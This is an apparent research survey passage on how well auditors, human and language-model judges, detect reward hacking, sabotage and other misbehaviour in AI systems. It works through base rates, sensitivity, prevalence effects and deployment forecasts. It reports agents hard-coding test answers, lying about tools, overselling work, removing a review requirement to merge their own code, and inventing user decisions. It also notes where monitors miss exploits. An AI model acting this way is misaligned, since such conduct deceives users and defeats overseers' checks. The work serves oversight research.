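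The results also depend on which parts of the transcript the detector reads. When Quan and colleagues removed the models' written reasoning from the transcripts, Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.95, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B's rose from 0.78 to 0.85. The reasoning contains useful evidence, but it may mislead a weak detector or make the transcript too long for it to judge well.

Jiang and colleagues built a different detector, also called HACKTRACE, that uses the numbers a model computes internally while it writes code, together with simple features of the finished files. They compared it with self-report probes, which add a question about honesty and a fixed answer to the transcript, run the model again, and read its internal state. At a false-positive rate of 1%, their detector caught 99% of shortcuts and the probes caught 91% to 93%.

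The two approaches have almost identical AUROCs when averaged over individual programming problems, at 0.997 for HACKTRACE and 0.990 to 0.993 for the probes. Yet at the 1% threshold, the probes miss seven to nine times as many shortcuts as HACKTRACE. An AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no auditor would use, so it helps to report sensitivity at a fixed false-positive rate.

The 99% figure is weak evidence of near-perfect detection because most of the labels came from another language model, GPT-5.4. A person who reviewed 305 of the test runs with AI assistance agreed with the labels on 97% of them. If a few per cent of the labels are wrong, the experiment can't distinguish a detector that catches 99% of shortcuts from one that catches 97%. HACKTRACE also needs access to a model's internal states, which outside auditors of commercial models seldom have.

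Jiang and colleagues also found that a detector's sensitivity depends on whether its training examples of exploitation include failed attempts. In the problems where the model could edit the tests, only 333 of 2,478 shortcut attempts succeeded, meaning that the code passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. Detectors trained to detect only these successes were good at recognising other successes, but they scored between 0.13 and 0.65 at ranking all attempts above honest runs, where 0.5 is guessing. Most attempts were labelled "clean" in their training data, so they learned to classify failed attempts as honest. Detectors trained to detect all attempts scored at least 0.96.

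### What balanced test sets conceal

Benchmarks for detectors often contain about as many exploits as clean cases. This balance measures sensitivity efficiently, but it makes precision look far better than it would be in use.

In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) studied "hidden intentions", meaning covert attempts by a chatbot to influence its users, such as promoting a product without saying so. They prompted small models to show ten kinds of this behaviour in half of their responses, then asked other models to detect it. For one kind, needlessly cautious refusals, GPT-4.1 had a sensitivity of 99% and a precision of 82%.

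Those two figures imply the false-positive rate. With equal numbers of positive and clean cases, precision is s/(s + f), so 0.82 = 0.99/(0.99 + f) and f is about 22%. At a base rate of 5%, the precision becomes

0.05 × 0.99 / (0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.22) ≈ 19%

At 1% it would be about 4%. The sensitivity is 99% throughout, and GPT-4.1 had the advantage of being told which behaviour to look for.

The judges performed worse when Srivastav and colleagues didn't tell them what to look for. The table uses the judges' average error rates over all ten kinds of behaviour, and the last column applies those rates to a population with a base rate of 1%.

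| Judge | F1 on the balanced test | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Share of flags right at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 75% | 98% | 66% | 1.5% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 69% | 60% | 4% | 13% |
| o3 | 57% | 48% | 3% | 14% |

Claude Opus 4 seems much better than o3 on the balanced test, but it flags two thirds of all responses. For every 10,000 responses, a reviewer would have to read more than 6,600 flags from Claude Opus 4, of which 98 would be correct, compared with about 345 from o3, of which 48 would be correct. The F1 score on that test is therefore a poor basis for choosing a judge for ordinary conversations, unless missing even one case is unacceptable.

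TRACE shows that a summary score can mislead even when the base rate is fixed. Deshpande and colleagues report a "Detection Rate" for GPT-5.2 of 45% when it judged transcripts one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. They describe the 63% as the share of hacks the model detected, but by their own definition it is a macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hacks and for benign transcripts. On TRACE's 268 hacks and 249 benign transcripts, a detector that flagged everything would catch every hack but have a macro F1 of 34%, while labeling transcripts by coin toss would score about 50%.

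GPT-5.2's true sensitivity could therefore be well above or below 45%. Unless the prompts or scoring differed a lot, that figure is also hard to reconcile with *RH-Detect*, where four cheaper models were right on 76% to 83% of cases from MALT and TRACE combined.

Balanced test sets also contain too few clean cases to measure a low false-positive rate. The sabotage study had 49 honest assignments, so even a perfect score would not have shown that the auditors were usable when sabotage is rare. If they had caught every case of sabotage and flagged no honest assignments, their false-positive rate could still have been about 6%, by the rule of three. At that rate, if 1% of assignments were sabotaged, only about 14% of their flags would be right.

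If 1% of cases contain exploits, even an auditor who catches every one would need to judge about 300 clean cases without a false alarm to show that at least half of the flags would be right. At a base rate of 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000. A test set for rare exploits should therefore consist mostly of clean cases. Of the test sets described here, only HACKTRACE's, with more than 32,000 clean runs, has enough to measure a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

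### Which auditors are good enough for what

The next table applies the three bars to the main results at a base rate of 1%. This assumes that each experiment's error rates hold at that base rate, which may well be optimistic. Gemini's sensitivity is estimated from its accuracy, and the GPT-4.1 row uses the results where it wasn't told what to look for.

| Auditor and test | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Misses in a million runs | Clean runs needed to rule out 1% | False alarms among those runs | Share of flags right |
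|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, sabotaged research | 55% | 35% | 4,500 | 548 | 190 | 1.6% |
| GPT-4.1, hidden intentions | 80% | 19% | 2,000 | 373 | 71 | 4% |
| GPT-5, *EvilGenie* | 83% | 1% | 1,700 | 358 | 4 | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, *RH-Detect* | 89% | 2.2% | 1,100 | 336 | 7 | 29% |
| HACKTRACE | 99% | 1% | 100 | 302 | 3 | 50% |

The auditors differ least in how many runs they need to rule out a rate of 1%. The best auditor needs 302 clean runs and the worst needs 548, because halving the sensitivity only doubles the number of runs. For this purpose even a mediocre detector is good enough, as long as someone can reliably dismiss its false alarms. For GPT-5 on coding problems, that means checking about four flags, which a person could do in an afternoon.

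For the sabotage auditors, it means about 190 flags, and it is unclear who could dismiss them, since they already come from a careful check, a 90-minute audit with experiments and AI help. Without a better check, the only evidence of sabotage is how far the flag rate rises above the 35% that honest work produces. Even if half of a company's projects were sabotaged, the flag rate would rise only to 45%. Telling that company apart from an entirely honest one would take around 260 audits, even if the auditors' false-positive rate were known exactly.

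Limiting missed exploits is much harder. If a developer can tolerate 100 misses in a million runs, HACKTRACE just meets that limit, though the errors in its labels are large enough to leave this in doubt. The others miss far more. A developer who relied on Gemini as the final check would miss about 1,100 exploits per million runs, and probably three times as many if the runs were as long as those in MALT and TRACE.

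GPT-5 catches fewer exploits on *EvilGenie* than Gemini does on *RH-Detect*, but a larger share of its flags would be right, which makes them more worth reviewing. That advantage might not hold on harder tasks. *EvilGenie* compares its results with METR's evaluation of GPT-5, where the monitor also missed 16.7% of hacks but wrongly flagged 4.6% of clean runs. METR found hacking in 2.3% of the runs in its evaluation. At that base rate, about 30% of flags would be right with METR's false-positive rate and 66% with *EvilGenie*'s.

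All of these figures start from the chance of catching one exploit in one run. *CleanScore* instead tests whole audits by planting score advantages of a known size and counting how many audits detect them. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, its strict rule for claiming an advantage caught a ten-point advantage in only 5% of audits. A clean result from such an audit would therefore give almost no reassurance. A 95% chance of catching the advantage at least once would require 59 independent audits.

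## Whether a measured sensitivity holds at another base rate

The formulas for missed exploits, clean runs and precision apply a sensitivity measured on one set of runs to another set. This works only if the auditor catches the same share of exploits in both. The shares may differ because an auditor may judge the same transcript differently when exploits are rare, or because the exploits in one set may be harder to catch. Psychologists have studied the first problem in people who search pictures for rare objects, and medical researchers have found the second in diagnostic tests.

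### People miss more when targets are rare

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools in cluttered pictures, somewhat like airport X-ray images. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

In auditing terms, sensitivity fell from 93% to 70%. Someone who tested these searchers on a balanced set and then gave them rare targets would see over four times as many misses as expected. The drop would matter less for an audit meant to rule out a rate, which would need only a third more clean runs.

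In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) ran a similar experiment with twenty young adults, ten of whom could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Pictures with a tool | Misses, no corrections | False alarms, no corrections | Misses, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 10% |

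Without corrections, misses tripled as tools became rare, while false alarms fell by more than 90%. People who demand more evidence before answering "yes" would produce this pattern even if they could still tell the pictures apart equally well. In the standard model, pictures with and without a target give two overlapping bell curves of evidence, and the distance between their centres measures the searcher's ability. Calculated from the error rates in the table, that distance is about 3.7 standard deviations at all three prevalences. Such close agreement is partly luck, because there were only about 17 false alarms in all. The AUROC would therefore have stayed above 0.99 while sensitivity fell from 90% to 69%.

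Fleck and Mitroff instead think people missed tools because they got so used to pressing the "absent" key that they pressed it before they could stop themselves. Letting people correct their answers cut misses in the rarest condition from 27% to 10%, so people had noticed most of the tools they first missed. Fleck and Mitroff's conclusion that prevalence doesn't affect searches people can correct goes too far, because misses still rose from 4% to 10% as tools became rarer, and a non-significant result from ten people is weak evidence of no effect. In three later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, corrections didn't remove the effect of prevalence.

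People may also give up sooner when targets are rare. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, searchers then look at fewer objects in each image. But haste can't be the whole explanation, because miss rates stayed fairly high when people were penalised for fast answers. In an experiment that the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, false alarms rose when 98% of the bags contained a target. A lower threshold for answering "present" would predict that rise, though people didn't give that answer any faster.

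Each mechanism suggests a different precaution for auditors. If their threshold moves, they can report a probability and let whoever runs the audit set the threshold. Auditors who stop early could be required to account for every part of a transcript, and those who make slips should be able to reopen a verdict.

### The effect among professionals

The best evidence from real work comes from breast screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. Six of the fourteen radiologists later read all 100 added cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer.

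The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers at work and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed at work were found by all six laboratory readers. The false-positive rate was 20% at work and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

A moved threshold doesn't seem to explain all of this. Under the bell-curve model, a fall in false positives from 27% to 20% should raise misses from 12% to only about 17%. The 30% miss rate comes from 50 readings and is compatible with anything from 18% to 45%. The laboratory also differed in that the radiologists knew they were in a study and nothing they found would change a patient's treatment. Evans and colleagues argue, reasonably, that motivation should have been higher at work, which makes it a poor explanation for the extra misses there.

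Not every study finds the effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses when lesions were rare, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. An earlier laboratory study of radiologists found that prevalence didn't change the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). A reanalysis of its data, cited by Evans and colleagues, found that the readers' confidence ratings had shifted, as they would if the threshold had moved. So an audit could have the same AUROC at two base rates but a different sensitivity at each.

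People's knowledge of the base rate may matter as much as the rate itself. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 80% or 20% of the displays. When people learned after each display whether they were right, they missed more Ts at 20%. Without that feedback, their miss rate didn't reliably change, but they raised more false alarms at 20%. Cox suggests that people without feedback may suspect they are missing targets and become more willing to report one. Fleck and Mitroff found more misses without giving feedback, but they had told people how rare the tools would be, which may have had a similar effect to feedback.

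Reviewers usually tell auditors of AI systems which flags were wrong, but nobody knows what the auditors missed. This one-sided feedback would probably push auditors towards flagging less. Shenoy and colleagues warn that their sabotage auditors might behave differently if they expected sabotage to be rare.

### Inserting known targets

Airport X-ray machines add images of fake threats to scans of real bags, partly to check on the screeners. This raises the prevalence of targets, so it might also help screeners miss a smaller share of them. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which newly trained screeners examined five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many banned objects. Their detection improved in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where threats were rare again.

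Most other remedies have done little. Wolfe and other researchers tried seven, including slowing people's answers and having them search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and that this also raised false alarms. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe showed people each image in two halves, which didn't help either. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people read each image.

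Inserted cases seem more useful for measuring sensitivity than for improving it. Evans and colleagues suggest using their method for routine quality checks, since it shows what radiologists catch in their ordinary work. An AI developer could do the same by planting exploits in the reviewers' normal queue. At a base rate of 0.1%, planting 50 exploits among 50,000 runs would raise the rate only to 0.2%.

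Planting one kind of exploit might not keep reviewers alert to others. Players of a mobile phone game about airport screening searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, they spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare items may also have been harder to recognise, but the gap is large enough that how well a reviewer catches common exploits may not predict how well they catch rare ones.

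### Whether language-model judges behave the same way

A language model that reads each transcript in a fresh conversation doesn't see the earlier ones, so a long run of clean transcripts can't make it more likely to answer "clean". With the same prompt and settings, it should judge a given transcript in much the same way whether exploits make up 50% or 0.1% of the queue. The base rate could still affect its judgement if the prompt states how common exploits are, or if the model judges several transcripts together.

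Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, tested how judging items together affects models' decisions. Five small open-weight models rated 2,000 social media comments for harm and graded 2,000 short student answers, first one at a time and then in batches of 25. Moving the items to new random batches changed 11% to 22% of the models' decisions. Trivial edits to the prompt, such as renaming the item labels, changed at most about 8%.

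One model, Gemma-4, rated 49% of comments as harmful when it judged them singly and 31% when it judged them in batches. Its AUROC barely changed (0.827 singly and 0.835 in batches), but many of its individual verdicts did. Xie and Alanwar adjusted the threshold, which removed only about half of the disagreement between the single and batched verdicts. So a sensitivity measured on single comments would not have held for batches.

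Xie and Alanwar also edited a model's earlier verdicts in a batch without changing the items. Lowering those verdicts by one level changed 8% to 54% of decisions on a later item. A judge that has just passed twenty clean transcripts might therefore treat the next one differently from a judge that has just flagged ten. But the batches were random draws from the same pool, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the share of harmful items changes.

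Evidence on the effect of telling a judge the base rate is even more indirect. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) gave safety judges extra information about the cases they were judging. Most judges kept their verdicts on a large majority of cases, and the verdicts they changed were generally on less familiar material. Telling a judge that exploits are rare might therefore have little effect on its verdicts about familiar exploits and more on those about unfamiliar ones, but this is a guess.

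Few studies seem to have directly tested how base rates affect language-model judges, although the experiment would be cheap. Researchers could show a judge the same transcripts twice, telling it once that half contain exploits and once that 1% do. They could then vary the real share in each batch. Without such results, it is safest to have the judge read one transcript at a time, with the same prompt in testing and in use.

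### When the exploits themselves change

Even an auditor whose verdicts never change can have a different sensitivity on a different set of exploits. The equivalent in medicine is the spectrum effect, in which a test performs differently because the patients differ. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating sensitivity and specificity as "inherently stable", but notes that population factors can change them. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* attributes such changes to the fact that most tests apply a cut-off to a continuous variable, and that a disease can be more severe in one population than in another.

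Suppose the severity of a condition follows a bell curve, everyone above a certain level counts as ill, and a test measures severity with a random error half as large as the spread in severity. If half of the population is ill, the test catches 85% of the ill people and wrongly flags 15% of the healthy ones. If the whole curve shifts down until only 1% are ill, most of the ill people are close to the dividing line, and the same test catches only 71% of them. It wrongly flags only 1.2% of the healthy people, because most of them are now far below the line.

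*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* uses a similar model and finds that sensitivity and specificity can vary by 30%. A test developed on patients with a suspected disease usually misses more cases when doctors use it to screen the general population.

Exploits also range from blatant to debatable, and the mix can change sharply when a developer fixes some of them. Suppose a model produces 100 exploits in 10,000 runs, of which 80 are crude and 20 are subtle. The auditor catches 90% of the crude exploits (72) and 20% of the subtle ones (4), for a sensitivity of 76%. If the developer then removes all the crude exploits and the auditor still catches 20% of the subtle ones, the base rate falls from 1% to 0.2% and the sensitivity falls to 20%.

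| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 100 | 20 |
| Exploits caught | 76 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 76% | 20% |
| Exploits estimated with the old sensitivity | 100 | about 5 |

The base rate has fallen by 80%, but correct flags have fallen by 95%. If the developer divides the 4 remaining flags by the old sensitivity of 76%, it will estimate that about 5 exploits remain when there are 20. A developer who uses the auditor's flags to decide what to fix, or trains the model against them, should expect to underestimate how many exploits remain, because most of the flags point to crude exploits.

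(This assumes that people have removed the false alarms. With a false-positive rate of 1%, total flags would fall only from 175 to 104, and the raw flag rate would understate the improvement.)

An audit that finds nothing also becomes less reassuring. With a sensitivity of 76%, about 1,970 clean runs would rule out the new base rate of 0.2% with 95% confidence. At the true sensitivity of 20%, an audit of that size has only a 55% chance of catching anything, and auditors would need about 7,500 clean runs for the same confidence.

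Better summary scores don't solve the problem. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing judges by the average of sensitivity and specificity, because it doesn't depend on prevalence. That is true if the proportion of exploits to clean runs is the only thing that changes. In the example, with a false-positive rate of 1%, the same auditor's balanced accuracy would fall from 87.5% to 59.5%.

The Rogan–Gladen correction has the same weakness. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a paper about online moderation, applies the correction on the condition that error rates are roughly the same for all items. It suggests estimating the false-positive rate on a validation sample from the same period as the content. This makes sense for sensitivity too, but a recent sample will contain few exploits when the base rate is low.

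Auditors can instead measure sensitivity separately for each kind of exploit and reweight the results when the mix changes. If half of the exploits were crude and half subtle, the sensitivity in the example would be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20%, or 55%. If nobody knows the new mix, the cautious choice is the lowest value, 20%. This method needs a labelled sample of each kind of exploit, and it can't estimate sensitivity for kinds that haven't been sampled.

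### What to report with a sensitivity

Others can reuse a measured sensitivity only if the audit report describes the mix of exploits. "The auditor caught 76%" is much less useful than "the auditor caught 72 of 80 hard-coded test answers and 4 of 20 subtler changes to the grader". Readers can apply the second version to a model with a different mix, and they can see that 4 out of 20 is a rough estimate. Auditors should also report whether the exploits were planted and whether they include failed attempts.

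A report of sensitivity must also state the prevalence during testing. If human reviewers were tested on a set in which half the transcripts contained exploits, their sensitivity at 1% prevalence could be about twenty percentage points lower, judging by studies of visual search and breast screening. This estimate is too uncertain to use as a correction, but it is a good reason to repeat the calculations with a lower sensitivity. For a language model that reads one transcript at a time, prevalence matters mainly if the kinds of exploits and clean runs change with it.

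A report of an audit's sensitivity must describe what the auditors were told to expect, including any stated base rate, the kinds of exploit they were looking for, and whether they learned the right answers as they went along. For a language-model judge, it should include the full prompt and the number of transcripts in each batch.

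## What is seen in deployed systems

Tests can measure how a model behaves when an answer is within its reach, but not how often that situation comes up in ordinary work. Companies that run AI systems can check this directly in their records of millions of real conversations and runs. But nobody planted the exploits in those records, so there is no answer key to check an auditor against. Deployed systems therefore provide good evidence about base rates but much weaker evidence about sensitivity.

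### Forecasting rates from real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI forecasts how often a new model will misbehave once released. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model, delete everything after each one, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated auditor searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. For each known kind, a grader (GPT-5 with a prompt written for that kind) labels every reply, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

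The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4 it tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. One of them, calculator hacking, is a form of reward hacking that first appeared in GPT-5.1, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. These are some of the rates per 100,000 turns:

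| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have finished work that it hadn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools or their results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

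The researchers revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release because they had improved the simulation, but they finalized them before looking at the observed rates. They correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple. Their forecast for calculator hacking implied a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of 1.5 times and states that the largest errors can be roughly 10 times, which understates the calculator hacking error.

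To find out why the simulated rates differed from those in real use, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates. The largest mismatches remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as the sampling software and the tools, and less from changes in what users asked. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can fix an environment more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

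The simplest competing forecast is that each behaviour's rate will stay the same as in the previous model. On the score the researchers chose in advance, the simulation did no better than this forecast. It came closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Behaviours that change this much matter most when deciding whether to release a model, but a developer can't know beforehand which ones they will be.

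The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, so a base rate measured in one week may not hold a week later. Changes to system prompts may explain part of this variation.

Comparing the forecast with real use doesn't test the graders' sensitivity. If a grader catches half of all cases both before and after release, a true rate of 200 per 100,000 turns would appear as 100 in both the forecast and real use, and the forecast would look perfect. Williams and colleagues write that the graders had been validated but may be imperfect. False alarms are easier to deal with than missed cases at these rates, because one person could read every flagged turn. GPT-5.4 voiced a suspicion that it was being tested in 2.2 of every 100,000 turns, or about 15 times in 700,000.

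Replaying real conversations also removes most of the signs a model could use to recognise a test. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 99% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests.

Agents are harder to replay because they act on files and websites that may have changed since the original run. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would also risk the harm that the researchers want to forecast. They therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses for 120,000 runs by OpenAI's internal coding agents. Another model then had to pick the real run from a pair containing one real and one simulated run. At first it chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the tool simulator the original run, a copy of the code, records of past tool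 calls and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

Outside auditors can't sample OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, did this with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, against 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. That is surprisingly accurate for conversations two or three years old. However, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents' work, including calculator hacking, so public chat data is a poor substitute for private data in forecasting reward hacking.

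### How rare a behaviour the audit could find

Conventional tests can miss a behaviour because nobody thought of the situation that triggers it. Williams and colleagues call this a lack of coverage, using the word more broadly than for the share of activity an auditor examines. They argue that when auditors replay a representative sample, catching the behaviour depends largely on whether the sample is large enough to contain it and whether the auditor recognises it.

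The number of turns read and the auditor's sensitivity are n and s in the earlier formula for the chance of finding at least one exploit, 1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 turns would appear about seven times in 700,000. An auditor with 50% sensitivity would have a 97% chance of catching it at least once, and one with 10% sensitivity would have a 50% chance. The second auditor would need to read three million turns to reach 95%. Reading more turns doesn't help an auditor who can't recognise the behaviour at all.

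Before looking at GPT-5.4's real conversations, Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in them at a rate of about 0.003% or more. They got this threshold as follows:

1. The sample contains about 700,000 turns.
2. The audit is assumed to discover any new kind of behaviour that appears at least ten times.
3. There may be up to ten new kinds, and the chance of overlooking any of them should be at most 5%, which leaves 0.5% for each.
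4. The threshold is the rate at which a behaviour has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Such a behaviour appears 20 times on average, and 20/700,000 is 0.0029%.

Sheahan and Carroll reach almost the same figure by a different route, though the match is a coincidence. They note that at a true rate of about 0.003%, 100,000 samples have a 95% chance of containing at least one event (the rule of three). An auditor could still miss that event. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, the true rate would have to be 0.006% if the auditor's sensitivity is 50%, and 0.03% if it is 10%.

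The registered threshold leaves more room for error because it requires ten appearances. If each appearance gives the auditor an independent chance to catch the behaviour and one catch is enough, a sensitivity of 26% gives a 95% chance of discovering it. But the chances may not be independent, because an auditor that sees nothing wrong with a fake web search once will probably see nothing wrong with it again.

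The audit of GPT-5.4's conversations found no new kind of behaviour, as predicted. The significance of this result depends on how strong the evidence is that the audit would have noticed one. In a retrospective test, the audit detected calculator hacking in simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, which Williams and colleagues call "limited positive evidence about sensitivity, based on one relatively prevalent behavior". One success in one attempt is compatible with any sensitivity above 5%. Calculator hacking was also the only new misalignment they knew of in these deployments, so the test couldn't include a behaviour that everyone had missed.

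### Coding agents at work

ChatGPT conversations contain less of the long, tool-heavy work that gives agents many chances to exploit a task. In August 2026, researchers published a count of misbehaviour in 8,600 real coding-agent sessions. Some were the researchers' own, and the rest came from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of open-source developers' sessions.

They looked for two behaviours. An agent "oversells" when it describes its work to the user more favourably than the record supports. It "evades monitoring" when it weakens or skips a check on its work without permission. In one session, a project required a person to approve changes to its main code. The agent removed the requirement, merged its own changes and then put the requirement back. In another, the agent had 16 questions for the user, but a faulty tool returned blank answers. The agent invented answers and recorded them as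 the user's decisions.

Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions using detailed instructions for each behaviour. The researchers tried the instructions on 100 random sessions, read the cases the judge called severe, and rewrote the instructions where they disagreed with the judge. They also checked the judge's verdicts against a small set of hand-labelled transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against every severe flag and decided whether it should stand. The judge found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the *SWE-chat* sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%.

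Most of these checks reduce false alarms, which were the researchers' main concern. The judge also had to treat a case as not severe if the evidence was unclear. This makes the severe cases more believable but probably lowers sensitivity. The researchers give no figure for sensitivity, but they say the judge found lies of omission harder to catch because it had to read a whole transcript to establish that something was missing. If nearly all the severe flags are right, the two rates are lower bounds.

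The 1.9% isn't a typical developer's rate, because almost half of the severe monitor evasion came from one user, whose projects had unusually explicit review rules. Without that user, the rate would be nearer 1%. But many sessions had no review process for the agent to evade, so the rate among sessions that did have one must be higher than the overall rate.

These rates aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's because the units differ. GPT-5.4 falsely claimed to have finished work in 0.26% of turns, while severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of coding sessions, a rate about seven times as high. A *SWE-chat* session contains about ten user prompts on average. If a model oversold independently in 0.26% of turns, about 2.6% of ten-turn sessions would contain a case. The definitions and the models also differ, so the similarity between 2.6% and 1.8% may be luck, but the sevenfold gap is not evidence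 that coding agents oversell more often.

### Extrapolating to rarer events

A random sample must be very large to contain rare behaviours. OpenAI says its simulations can't measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million messages would happen about 100 times in a billion, but a sample of a million would probably contain none.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast such failures from small tests. A language model's replies vary, so a query that gets a harmless reply once may get a harmful one the next time. Jones and colleagues estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that it gets a harmful reply. Queries that got harmless replies can have very different elicitation probabilities, and most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest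 ones.

They measure these probabilities by sampling many replies to each query, or by having the model calculate the probability of a particular bad reply. They then rank the queries and look at how the highest probabilities grow as the test gets larger. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst 1% have at least a one-in-a-million chance of a bad reply and the worst 0.1% at least a one-in-10,000 chance. Written as powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrank by a third when the queries became ten times rarer. The method assumes that this continues:

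| Worst queries | Minimum chance of a bad reply | Exponent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −6 | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −4 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | −2.67 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | −1.78 | forecast |

The pattern comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three kinds of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of values above a given level falls roughly in a straight line. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score

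ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and assume that the highest scores behave this way, so that the score exceeded by one query in n satisfies

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

They estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to a larger n, and convert the result back into a probability. They can also use the forecast probabilities p₁ to pₙ to calculate the chance of at least one bad reply in a whole deployment, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

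The main experiments used AI-written requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The Gumbel method's forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the probability, which is the worse mistake for safety, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

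Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a system prompt would lead a model to choose a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question. They used only test sets in which no prompt had done so. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average. That is much worse than the typical error in OpenAI's simulations, which had events to count. The rule of three would have given only an upper limit on the rate.

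In this example, an auditor that misses some bad replies changes the forecast surprisingly little. If it catches only half of them, every measured probability is halved, and the forecast for the worst query in 100,000 falls from about 1 in 60 to 1 in 100. The extrapolation can easily be wrong by more than that. But if the auditor never recognises the behaviour, every measured probability is zero and there is nothing to extrapolate.

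The researchers never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the size of the test, and forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would span six. They also assumed that real queries resemble those in the test. The method may be impractical for reward hacking in long tasks, because sampling hundreds of a coding agent's runs takes far more compute than sampling hundreds of short replies.

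### Noticing, recording and acting

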